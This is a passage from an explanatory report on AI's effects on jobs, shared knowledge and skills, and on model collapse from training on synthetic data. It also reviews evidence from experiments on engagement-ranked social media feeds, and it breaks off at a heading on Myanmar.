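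SIEPR gives reasons to doubt some of the companies that cite AI when they announce layoffs. Several had hired too many people during the pandemic, and others wanted cash to invest in AI. Human resources executives reported that AI's effect was clearer in jobs that firms had combined or never filled. If AI reduces employment mainly in this way, counting layoffs would understate its effect, and a tax based on layoffs would miss much of it.

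Adoption is growing from a fairly low level. In the Census Bureau's survey, which SIEPR treats as the most conservative measure, about 20% of American firms used AI. Pieces from August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok report a rise from 18% to 22% over eight months on the same question. Figures from before November 2025 are not comparable, because until then the survey covered only AI used in producing goods and services. Surveys of workers give higher figures. In one, more than 40% of employed people used AI at work.

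Firms can also use AI without replacing workers, which doesn't fit easily into a model where every automated task puts one worker out of a job. In the Census data, only 5% of firms reported any effect on employment, and as many reported gains as losses. In a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, 80% of executives said that AI had not yet changed their headcount or improved productivity. A large Danish study found that workers' tasks changed when they adopted AI, but their jobs, hours and earnings did not. Another study SIEPR cites found that employment grew by 10% in the two years after firms adopted business AI tools, though growing firms may be more likely to buy such tools.

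It doesn't refute the model either. If firms had automated 2% of tasks in the worked example, their sales would have fallen by 0.7% of the original wage bill, too little to distinguish from an ordinary change in demand. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas write that they have identified a structural vulnerability and are not diagnosing a current crisis. They would look for profits falling across an industry, most probably one with many small firms, while it lays off large numbers of people. Fornaro and Wolf's warning signs are rapid productivity growth with high inflation and a weak labour market.

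#### Young workers

The clearest sign of trouble comes from records of the payroll company ADP, analysed by the Stanford researchers Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. In May, Fortune (2026) cited their finding of a 16% relative fall in employment since late 2022 among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI. Their August 2026 update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, put employment in that group 19% below that of its peers. SIEPR shows that older workers' employment has held steady or grown in two of the exposed occupations, software development and customer service.

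The timing is evidence against AI as the cause, because hiring began to fall around 2022, when AI models could do little of this work. Two studies find that hiring in exposed occupations started to decline after the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates sharply in March 2022, but before ChatGPT came out eight months later. Other research points to remote work. Beginners learn less when they aren't in the office with experienced colleagues, so firms that went remote had a reason to prefer people who already knew the job.

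Brynjolfsson and his colleagues responded by adding controls for such causes, and found that the fall among entry-level workers isn't notable until 2024. That weakens the claim that AI caused the first two years of the decline, but makes it more plausible that AI caused the later decline, because by then the models were much better and more firms used them. Studies in the United States and Britain have found similar falls in the hiring of young workers. Fortune reports that a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, points out that entry-level employment rose in jobs where AI assists people.

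Even if AI caused the whole decline, the decline would be a small part of the demand problem in these models, because people at the start of their careers earn a small share of all wages. Hiring fewer of them may do more harm to the supply of skilled workers, because fewer people would learn the work.

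## Is AI wearing down the human knowledge and skill it depends on?

A programmer who spends an afternoon tracking down a rare bug fixes her system and learns something about the software. If she writes up what she found on a public forum such as Stack Overflow, she also helps others who run into the same bug. When an AI assistant fixes the bug in a minute, her system still works, but she learns less and has nothing to write up.

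Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) built an economic model of this in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In their model, a community can lose all its shared knowledge even though each member uses AI sensibly and the AI's advice stays accurate. They call this lasting state *knowledge collapse*. The working paper has no data of its own, so it shows what could happen under its assumptions.

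### How shared knowledge could vanish

Every decision in the model has a general part and a specific part. A doctor, for example, has to know how a disease works (general) and what this patient's symptoms mean (specific). She makes a judgement about each, and a judgement is right if it is close enough to the truth. Knowing what the symptoms mean doesn't help her at all if she doesn't understand the disease.

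How often she is right depends on her *precision*, which is one divided by the variance of her error.

1. Each person chooses an amount of effort, e, to put into learning. It costs her e^α/α, where α is greater than 1, so each extra bit of effort costs more than the last.
2. Her effort gives her private information about her own case. Her precision on the specific part is σ⁻² + λe + τ: what she knew already, what her effort adds and what the AI's advice adds.
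3. The same effort also produces a thin public signal about the general part. One person's signal is negligible, but the community pools them all, which adds Se to the precision of general knowledge, X. S is larger when more people share what they learn.
4. The world changes. New diseases and new software versions appear, so part of what the community knew goes out of date. The next generation starts with a precision of 1/(D + 1/(X + Se)), where D measures how much has changed.

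Nobody considers step 3 when deciding how much to learn, because the signal one person adds to the pool makes practically no difference to her own decisions. Each of the 20 hospitals in the earlier example bore a twentieth of the damage from its own training cuts, but here each person bears almost none of the damage from learning less. When AI advice improves, people sensibly put in less effort and add less to the pool, so general knowledge shrinks. They then put in even less effort, because someone who barely understands the disease gains little from studying the patient.

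Whether this spiral continues until no knowledge is left depends on how strongly people's effort responds to its reward. The *elasticity* of effort is the percentage by which effort changes when its reward changes by 1%, and in this model it equals 1/(α − 1). If it is above 4, a community with very little knowledge puts in too little effort to maintain it. In that case, below a critical level of AI accuracy, the community's knowledge either settles at a high level or falls to zero, depending on how much it started with. Above that level of accuracy, its knowledge always falls to zero.

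The table shows where a community that starts with plenty of knowledge ends up. The parameter values are only illustrative: α = 1.2 (an elasticity of 5), σ⁻² = 1, λ = 4, S = 40 and D = 0.1. The payoff from a decision is 1 if both parts are right and 0 otherwise, and welfare is the average payoff minus the cost of effort.

| AI's precision, τ | Effort (no AI = 100) | General part right | Specific part right | Both right | Welfare |
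|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 97% | 77% | 74% | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 43 | 94% | 79% | 74% | 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 7 | 79% | 82% | 65% | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 62% | 83% | 52% | 0.52 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0% | 84% | 0% | 0 |

AI raises welfare at first because people get equally good results with less than half the effort. Once its precision passes about 0.45, further increases lower welfare, because advice that is already good can improve decisions only slightly, while each further loss of general knowledge does more damage than the last. At a precision of about 0.91, the high level of knowledge disappears, which is why the last two rows differ so much.

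The people living through this would have trouble noticing it. If AI with a precision of 1.0 arrived in a community that had none, the share of decisions with both parts right would jump from 74% to 82% in the first generation. It would then slip to 79%, 76% and 73%, so the first three generations would all get better results than before. (A generation is one round of the model, which in software might last only a few years.)

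The developer of the AI might not notice either. The model holds τ fixed even if general knowledge declines, so a developer that tracked the accuracy of its advice would see no decline in any row. This matters for premise 3, which requires the damage to lower the system's own score. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) expect that it would, because AI draws on the same human knowledge that is declining. Acemoglu and colleagues make a similar point in words, but their basic equations leave it out.

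With an elasticity below 4, there is no trap. If any knowledge remains, people put in enough effort to rebuild the stock to a single stable level. But that level still falls as AI improves, and welfare approaches zero as its advice becomes perfect.

### How sharply do people stop learning?

An elasticity of 4 is high. It means that if the reward for learning falls by 10%, people cut their effort by about a third (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Kallel and El Louadi point out that the paper's conclusions depend on this number, which the paper doesn't measure. They expect it to vary widely between occupations. Doctors, lawyers and engineers have licences, reputations and legal liability to think about, and they don't abandon their training because a machine answers well. Acemoglu and colleagues agree that compulsory training in medicine makes effort there less elastic.

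Kallel and El Louadi also object that people who stop learning may put that effort into something else, whereas in the model they save it. A programmer who no longer spends her afternoons on bugs might instead maintain a public software library, which could add more to shared knowledge than her forum posts did. If people systematically did this, Kallel and El Louadi write, the model's central mechanism would fail outright.

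They propose to measure the response by comparing teams that receive AI assistants at different times and counting the documentation, answers and explanations each team makes public. Even a good study of this kind would capture only short-run effects, because habits and professional norms may take much longer to change, in either direction.

The threshold of 4 also assumes that the public signal shrinks in proportion to effort. In an extension, Acemoglu and colleagues let it shrink in proportion to effort raised to the power β, and the threshold becomes 4/β. If β is 2, halving effort cuts the public signal to a quarter, and an elasticity of 2 is enough for a trap. If β is 0.5, a trap requires an elasticity of 8. Writing up a solution is plausibly the first thing a busy programmer drops, which would put β above 1, but nobody has measured β either.

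### A small inflow makes a large difference

Knowledge falls to exactly zero only because all of it is assumed to come from people who are learning for private reasons. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption by adding *synthetic data*, which AI generates without human effort. They think it is a source of novelty where a computer can check the answers, as in games, the search for faster algorithms and formal proofs. They expect it to become self-referential in open-ended writing, where no such check exists.

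With a fixed inflow of this kind, general knowledge can no longer settle at zero. In the last row of the table, for example, suppose synthetic data adds 0.1 to general precision in every generation, about 2% of what people added before AI. The community then gets the general part right 76% of the time and both parts right 64% of the time, which is ten points worse than without AI but far from zero. Kallel and El Louadi object that the model lets AI add no general knowledge, citing the protein structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold. Their objection therefore applies only to the basic version of the model. In the extension, general knowledge still falls as advice gets more accurate.

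People could also provide the inflow. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that everyone in the model is the same age and learns for the same reason. She notes that in every human population anthropologists have studied, roughly a third of adult women are past childbearing age and still productive, and much of their work supports the young. Senior doctors and engineers do something similar when they teach, set standards and correct textbooks. AI advice doesn't reduce their reason to do this work, because they don't do it to solve their own cases. Mathematically, their work is the same as the synthetic inflow, and it removes the trap at zero.

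This is a good objection to the model as written, but the older generation also has to be replaced. Today's senior doctors worked through difficult cases without AI when they were juniors. If today's juniors don't, the inflow will last only until the present experts retire.

### Less accurate on purpose

Acemoglu and colleagues propose limiting the accuracy of AI advice by adding random error, because accurate advice discourages learning. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary by the MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, describes two phases. A temporary moratorium on AI recommendations lets knowledge recover, and a permanent cap then holds accuracy at the level best for welfare. In the table's example, the cap would be about 0.45, half the level at which knowledge collapses.

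A moratorium works only if the community still knows enough to recover without AI. In the example, it nearly always does. Even if people got the general part right only 1% of the time, knowledge would eventually grow back, though extremely slowly. So the model gives premise 5 less support than its name suggests, because that premise requires damage that lasts after the system is switched off.

Kallel and El Louadi doubt that anyone could enforce a cap. No developer wants to degrade its own product, accuracy is hard to define in law, and countries that lead in AI have little interest in an international limit. They think rules for single professions are more realistic. A cap also raises an ethical problem, because doctors would be giving some patients worse advice than they could, to benefit later patients. Robbins compares the policy to spoiling the food supply so that children learn to forage.

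Kallel and El Louadi see far more promise in pooling human knowledge better, for example through public forums, professional networks and open repositories. In the model, better pooling always raises welfare, but the returns diminish steeply because, for large communities, the critical level of accuracy rises only with the logarithm of the pool's size.

How developers build AI may also matter. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI that trains on people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. If the AI updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data will reliably improve what people learn. In the model, several local systems, each trained on one community or topic, do better than a single global one.

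### AI trained on AI

Developers also depend directly on human knowledge, because human writing is their main training data. As AI text spreads across the web, new models increasingly learn from the output of older ones. This can make the new models' output less accurate and less varied, a problem called *model collapse*.

When AI models are trained on text generated by earlier models, rare topics disappear first. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions a certain disease, and a model generates 1,000 sentences to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If that happens, a successor trained only on those sentences can't learn about the disease, and each later generation may lose other topics.

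Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known demonstration in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses between at each step, so lower is better. Perplexity rose from 20 to 28 when they kept none of the original articles. When they mixed in a random 10% of the originals each time, performance declined only slightly.

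Developers are unlikely to throw away human text when they train new models. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of training each generation, either replacing the old data with new AI-generated data or keeping the old data and adding the new. In language models with 9 to 125 million parameters, error grew with every generation when data was replaced, but stayed level or fell when it accumulated. Models that generate faces still got worse when data accumulated, though much more slowly, and they lost details such as glasses.

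They also proved the difference for simple linear models. Under replacement, every generation adds the same amount of error, so ten generations add ten times as much as one. Under accumulation, generation i adds an error proportional to 1/i², so the total never exceeds about 1.64 times what the first generation added. The experiments used small models, and the "real" text in the language experiments was children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

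*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) has a bleaker finding, that mixing in real data doesn't remove the harm unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. According to the survey *Context Collapse* (2026), as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt further improvement. The 2024 finding conflicts less than it appears to with that of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because the two papers define collapse differently. For Gerstgrasser and colleagues, it means error that keeps growing from one generation to the next. In *Strong Model Collapse*, it means that a model trained on the mixture does worse than one trained on real data alone, and more data can't close the gap. Both findings can be true, and only continually growing error would ruin AI. *Position* (2025), a paper on these definitions, adds that when data accumulate, the human share falls towards zero even though error stays bounded.

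More recent work examines how much human text is needed to prevent model collapse. Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, ran 192 chains of training with GPT-2, an early language model, and found that the share of synthetic text in the training data mattered most. The proportion of distinct word pairs in the output, a measure of variety, fell from 0.68 to 0.38. Mixing text from several models helped slightly when all the data were synthetic, but made no difference when half were. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) finds that developers who collect new human data for every generation can prevent collapse by giving those data enough weight. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) reviews work which found that checking synthetic text before using it also helps.

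So a developer that keeps its archive of human text has good protection against model collapse, but much less against knowledge collapse. The model-collapse experiments test every generation against the same original text, whereas Acemoglu and colleagues model a world that keeps changing. An archive from 2022 can keep a model's language varied, but it won't cover a bug in software released last month.

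Released models kept improving through 2026. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose from 150 in August 2025 to 167 in September 2026. This is strong evidence that synthetic text on the web had not yet crippled AI development. It is weaker evidence that the text did no harm, because developers were also using more computing power and training on problems with checkable answers, and the gains from these changes could hide a loss. Benchmarks of difficult questions are also a poor measure of how varied a model's output is or how well it retains rare facts. *Dream machine* (2026), a work on AI and the creative economy, calls the published evidence on such losses in recent models mixed, and notes that most companies don't disclose how far they filter out synthetic text. Model scores also don't measure how much people know.

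### If AI got worse as more people used it

Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, ask what model collapse would do to society. In their "collaboration game", people work in pairs and share the result equally. Each person can do her part herself, hand it to AI or do nothing.

In one of their examples, when both partners do their own work, each gets 4.5 at a cost of 2, a net payoff of 2.5. Using AI costs only 1.5, and at first its work is as good as a person's, but its quality falls as more people use it, by 2 if everyone does. Someone who switches to AI saves 0.5 and bears only half of the drop in the quality of her part, because her partner bears the other half. People therefore keep switching until AI's quality has dropped by 1, which happens when half of them use it. The average payoff is then 2.25, 10%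 lower than before AI existed.

Baumann and colleagues prove that this happens whenever people would do the task without AI and AI gets worse quickly enough that some of them keep doing it unaided. They call such tasks "poetry". If AI gets worse only slowly, everyone ends up using it, and people gain only if the saved effort outweighs the lost quality. For "busy-work" that nobody would do unaided, such as transcribing meetings, AI always raises welfare. But habit can spread the harm, because people who get used to AI for transcription may start using it for tasks where everyone would be better off without it.

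According to the abstract, without intervention AI adoption "will assuredly and profoundly reduce collective welfare". That is far too strong, because the result assumes that AI gets worse as its use spreads, whereas AI has improved as its use has spread since 2022. The game also leaves out developers, who could keep offering last year's model if this year's were worse. The half-share argument is the paper's more lasting contribution, and it applies to any careless work that a colleague has to put up with.

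### What has happened to public knowledge

The best field evidence comes from Stack Overflow, where programmers post and answer questions in public. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares activity there with activity on similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and on mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less capable at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about a quarter relative to these sites. Experienced and inexperienced users cut back by similar amounts, and the average quality of posts, judged by users' votes, didn't change significantly, so ChatGPT wasn't replacing only beginners' questions.

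Kallel and El Louadi report that activity has kept falling since, to levels last seen years earlier. The comparison sites allow a fairly confident claim about the first six months, but they don't cover the later fall, which may also have other causes.

According to Acemoglu and colleagues, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that people read and wrote less on Wikipedia about topics where ChatGPT is a good substitute. After improving its bot detection, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen by roughly 8% in a year. It attributed the fall to AI answers in search engines and young people's preference for video.

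News sites and other publishers face a similar loss of visitors. The Pew Research Center (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google search produced an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary result 8% of the time, compared with 15% when it didn't. They clicked on a source inside the summary 1% of the time. The two kinds of search are not quite comparable, because Google tends to produce summaries for questions that a short text can answer. But if the summaries cause even part of the difference, publishers lose some of the advertising income that pays for the reporting the summaries draw on.

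These figures show that people are adding less to public knowledge. It is harder to tell whether the total is shrinking, since Stack Overflow's old answers are still online and many of the missing questions may have been repeats. Kallel and El Louadi also raise the possibility that the reasoning has moved to private chats, company wikis and AI training data. In that case the knowledge still exists, but AI companies hold much of it. A company whose assistant fixes a million bugs can learn from its logs which fixes worked, and may have better data than Stack Overflow ever did. Its product would keep improving while other people lost access to the evidence. That would make the company more powerful, but it would weaken the argument that AI destroys what it depends on.

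### Experts out of practice

Unlike knowledge on a website, skill fades without practice. Trivedi and colleagues imagined senior radiologists who lose practice because AI reads their scans. A study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, has measured something close to this.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied four centres in Poland that introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. The doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they continued to do some without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI.

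A drop of six points in three months is large. But the study wasn't a randomised trial, so the patients in the second period may have differed from those in the first. It also doesn't show whether the doctors had lost skill or were less attentive without the highlighting they had grown used to. If they were less attentive, a few weeks without AI might restore their attention.

Laboratory evidence is more limited. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) found that people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker connectivity between brain regions than people who wrote unaided, and that most of the model users couldn't quote their own essays afterwards. Kallel and El Louadi consider this weak evidence because the experiment was small and short, and neuroscientists dispute what the brain measurements mean.

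### Novices who never practise

Some of the best evidence on beginners suggests that AI can build their skill rather than wear it down. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average, and the least experienced gained the most. During outages, agents who had used the assistant still worked faster than they had before getting it, so they had apparently learned from its suggestions.

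The assistant had learned from the conversations of the company's best agents, and it passed their methods on to beginners. The best agents gained little from using it. Sharing methods this way works as long as somebody keeps inventing better ones, but the study wasn't designed to test whether anyone would.

All these beginners had jobs in which they could learn. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models what happens when firms automate the entry-level work itself. In his model, beginners pick up tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down, by working alongside experts. Automating the beginners' tasks raises output at once, but fewer people become experts later, and each new generation starts from a lower level of skill. The falling employment of young workers in jobs exposed to AI may be an early sign of this, if AI is the cause.

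*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) explains why a firm might not notice that it is losing skills. AI produces plausible output, so managers wrongly conclude that it has replaced the skill behind the output, an error Rohde calls "capability masking", and they stop hiring juniors. The firm then gradually loses the people who can check the AI's work, understand why old systems behave as they do, and train successors. Rohde calls this loss "capability erosion". The paper brings together other people's research and doesn't measure the erosion directly.

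One of Rohde's main pieces of evidence is a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had sped them up. The trial supports the claim that people misjudge what AI does for them, but it doesn't show that anyone lost skill, and the tools were far weaker than those of late 2026. Better tools make it safer to do without junior programmers today, but they also give people fewer chances to become senior ones.

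A firm that sees the problem may still not train juniors, because once trained they can leave for a rival that trained nobody. In *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, Fetzer suggests that Britain's skilled trades have already suffered a form of knowledge collapse for this reason, without AI being involved. He offers no data, but if he is right, the example also shows how limited such a loss can be, since Britain has struggled to find enough skilled tradespeople but has continued to feed and govern itself.

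Ide's own estimate of the damage is modest too. He calculates that automating entry-level work could lower long-run US growth by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points a year. If the economy would otherwise have grown at 2% a year, the upper estimate would leave it about 10% smaller after 30 years than it would have been, but still larger than it is today.

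## What did engagement-maximising feeds do to their users and to the platforms?

Social media feeds allow a more direct test of the collapse argument than Ide's estimate, which comes from a model of something firms may be starting to do, because companies have run feeds on billions of people for well over a decade. Each feed is a narrow system that raises a score based on what people click, share and watch. In his Korea Times column, Acemoglu blames social media's harm on the same preoccupation with growth and a few narrow numbers that he sees in AI laboratories.

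Carl Shulman, replying to Christiano, predicted that people would use well-aligned AI to reverse things like click-maximising on Facebook. Some people tried to reverse it before such AI was available.

### How a feed ranks posts

Facebook has far more posts to show a user each day than she will read, so it ranks them. The ranking system predicts how likely she is to like, comment on, share or keep watching each post. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the post with the highest total first. Engineers set the weights, usually by showing different versions of the feed to random groups of users and keeping the version that does best on the company's measures.

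Other platforms work similarly. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would stay on a post for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

Companies use engagement scores as a proxy for user satisfaction, which they can't observe. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, quote a 2012 Google post saying that longer viewing on YouTube "signals to us that they're happier with the content". Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, said that rewarding longer viewing favoured conspiracy theories, because viewers who think the rest of the media is lying keep watching YouTube. His account is plausible, but later studies found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions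 and links from other sites, so recommendations were not the only route.

### Facebook's change of metric in 2018

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", such as conversations between friends, over posts and videos that people consume passively. He warned that time spent on the site would probably fall. Later that month he told investors that showing fewer viral videos had already cut time on the site by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly 5%.

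On this account, the company saw that its metric was misleading and accepted a decline in it. Internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed in 2021 also show a more self-interested motive. The Wall Street Journal used them to report that comments, likes and original posts declined during 2017, and that staff feared people would eventually stop using Facebook.

The documents also give the new weights. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare 5, and a substantial comment 30. Substantial comments counted as meaningful interactions even when they were part of an argument between strangers. Suppose a user has a 30% chance of liking her cousin's holiday photo and a 1% chance of writing a substantial comment on it. The photo scores 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60. A post attacking a politician has a 5% chance of a like, a 5% chance of an angry reaction and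 a 4% chance of a substantial comment. It scores 0.05 + 0.25 + 1.20 = 1.50, so it goes above the photo, even though she is six times as likely to like the photo.

Facebook's researchers wrote that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among the reshares that the new weights encouraged. European political parties told the company that they had made their posts more negative to reach people, and one Polish party's staff estimated that its share of negative posts had risen from half to 80%. Facebook denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions. Haugen, who chose the documents, was a critic of the company. The parties had an obvious interest in blaming an algorithm for their own tone, but they were also describing how they themselves had responded to the incentive.

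Facebook tried twice in 2020 to fix the weights, with different results. Staff reduced the influence of predicted reshares on political and health posts, but according to a memo, Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change if it materially reduced the company's interaction metric. In September, Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. According to documents reported by the Washington Post, users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and used Facebook as much as before. The company could therefore remove at least one harmful part of its metric without reducing use, but it took about three years to do so.

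### Do people want what the feed selects?

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown to each of 806 American users, along with the ten most recent posts from the accounts that user followed. Each user then rated both sets without being told which posts the algorithm had chosen.

The differences are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely ratings vary. A rise of 0.1 SD would move someone in the middle of a group past about 4% of the others. The posts the algorithm chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24 SD). Users said that these posts made them feel worse about their opponents (by 0.17 SD). They also valued the algorithm's political posts less than the most recent ones (by 0.18 SD), but across all topics they slightly preferred the algorithm's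 choices (by 0.06 SD).

Engagement was therefore a tolerable guide to what people wanted from Twitter in general, but a bad one for political posts. Ranking by users' own ratings instead would also have a drawback. When Milli and colleagues simulated such a feed, it showed less anger and hostility, but mostly because posts from the other political side disappeared. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same.

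### What happens when people leave or get a different feed?

Posts that make people feel worse for a moment may not affect them for long. Experiments that run for weeks are better evidence of lasting effects, and the simplest ones have participants stop using the platform altogether.

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known example. The researchers paid people $102 to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections, and compared them with people who would have accepted the offer but didn't receive it. The two groups totalled about 1,700 people. Those who deactivated gained about an hour a day. Their well-being rose by 0.09 SD, they knew less about the news, and several weeks later they were still using Facebook about a fifth less. An index of political polarisation also fell, by 0.16 SD, but much of that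 came from a question about which news they had seen. Their feelings towards the two parties didn't change significantly.

*Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* repeated the experiment during the 2022 French presidential election and pooled the results with earlier studies. On average, deactivation raised well-being by 0.05 standard deviations. This effect is small, but it could be large for some people.

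Around the 2020 US election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let academics change the feeds of consenting users for three months. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some of about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual one. One hypothesis, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, was that this would reduce polarisation. Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more content from untrustworthy sources and, on Facebook, less uncivil language. Their political attitudes did not measurably change.

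A second experiment removed all reshared posts from the feeds of some of 23,000 users, and Princeton SPIA (2023) reports that this did not detectably affect their opinions either. A third, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), reduced the share of posts from politically like-minded sources in people's feeds from 54% to 36%. Among 23,377 users, this had no measurable effect on eight attitudes, and the results ruled out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each. One reason may be that only about 7% of the posts the median user saw were political.

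The same project paid users to deactivate Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the election. About 35,000 people took part, and the effects on polarisation were again close to zero. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, a September 2026 paper, describes similarly limited and mixed evidence on false beliefs.

#### Targeting hostile posts

More recent experiments changed the feed based on what posts said. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a language model to find posts on X that expressed, for example, hatred of the other party or support for political violence. Their browser extension moved such posts down the feed for some users and added more of them for others. The experiment lasted ten days, with the changes running for the last seven, and 1,256 people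 completed it.

People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than the comparison group, on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. They measured these feelings the day after the experiment, so the changes could have faded soon afterwards, as the effects on anger and sadness already had.

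Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer and larger test. For six months around the 2024 election, they gave 9,386 people either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X. One added news from reliable sources, and another favoured posts likely to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats. Together, the alternatives reduced polarisation by about 0.03 SD, or 1.5 degrees on the same kind of scale. Well-being, knowledge of the news and support for political violence did not change. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

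Daily use barely changed, falling by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit and rising by 0.32 minutes on X. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement. If these results hold across whole platforms, companies have been accepting some avoidable hostility in exchange for very little extra use.

#### Turning the algorithm on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, noticed that most earlier experiments switched an algorithm off. In the summer of 2023 they assigned 4,965 American X users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed, and switching from it to the chronological feed had no significant effect on users' politics.

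For users of the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 SD and moved their views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 SD. Switching in either direction did not affect how people felt about the other party. The algorithm promoted conservative activists, and users began following them and continued to do so after the algorithm was off. Turning off an algorithmic feed may therefore not undo its earlier effects.

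Premise 5 requires damage that outlasts the optimiser, and this is a rare measurement of such damage, or at least of lasting change. It comes from a minority of users who had avoided the default feed, and it doesn't show whether X's algorithm favoured activists because their posts drew engagement or for some other reason.

### What a short experiment can miss

The null results of the 2020 studies don't rule out a large long-term effect of Facebook's algorithm on partisan hostility. According to the economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, hostility between American partisans rose by about 1.08 SD between 1978 and 2020, or 0.026 SD a year. Participants in the 2020 studies had spent about six weeks without the algorithm when researchers asked about their attitudes. Even if the algorithm caused all of an average year's increase, six weeks without it would prevent a rise of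 only about 0.003 SD. The experiments' margin of error was roughly ten times that.

When one person switches feeds, her friends and relatives still see the old feed, and politicians still write for it. Milli and colleagues point out that an algorithm can change what people post, as the Polish party said had happened. If it does, someone who moves to a chronological feed sees the same angry posts in a different order. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) addresses this problem by modelling a feed change that reaches a growing share of users. In the model, a chronological feed lowers average engagement but spreads it more evenly across the accounts that people already follow.

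The normal feed can also change during an experiment. Around the start of November 2020, while the chronological-feed study was running, Meta made 63 emergency changes to reduce untrustworthy news about the election. Critics of the study calculated that these changes cut views of misinformation by at least 24%, University College Dublin reports. For part of its run, the study therefore compared a chronological feed with an algorithm that showed less misinformation than usual.

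None of this is evidence that a large effect exists. Effects on a whole society could also be smaller than those on individuals, because people may seek out what the feed stops giving them. When Nyhan and colleagues showed users fewer like-minded posts, the users engaged with a larger share of those they still saw. Social media is also unlikely to be the main cause of American polarisation, which was rising for decades before Facebook existed. Between 1996 and 2012, polarisation rose fastest among the groups least likely to be online. Several other rich countries adopted the same platforms without a similar rise. The feeds may have made American politics somewhat more hostile, but the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

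### Myanmar, 2017

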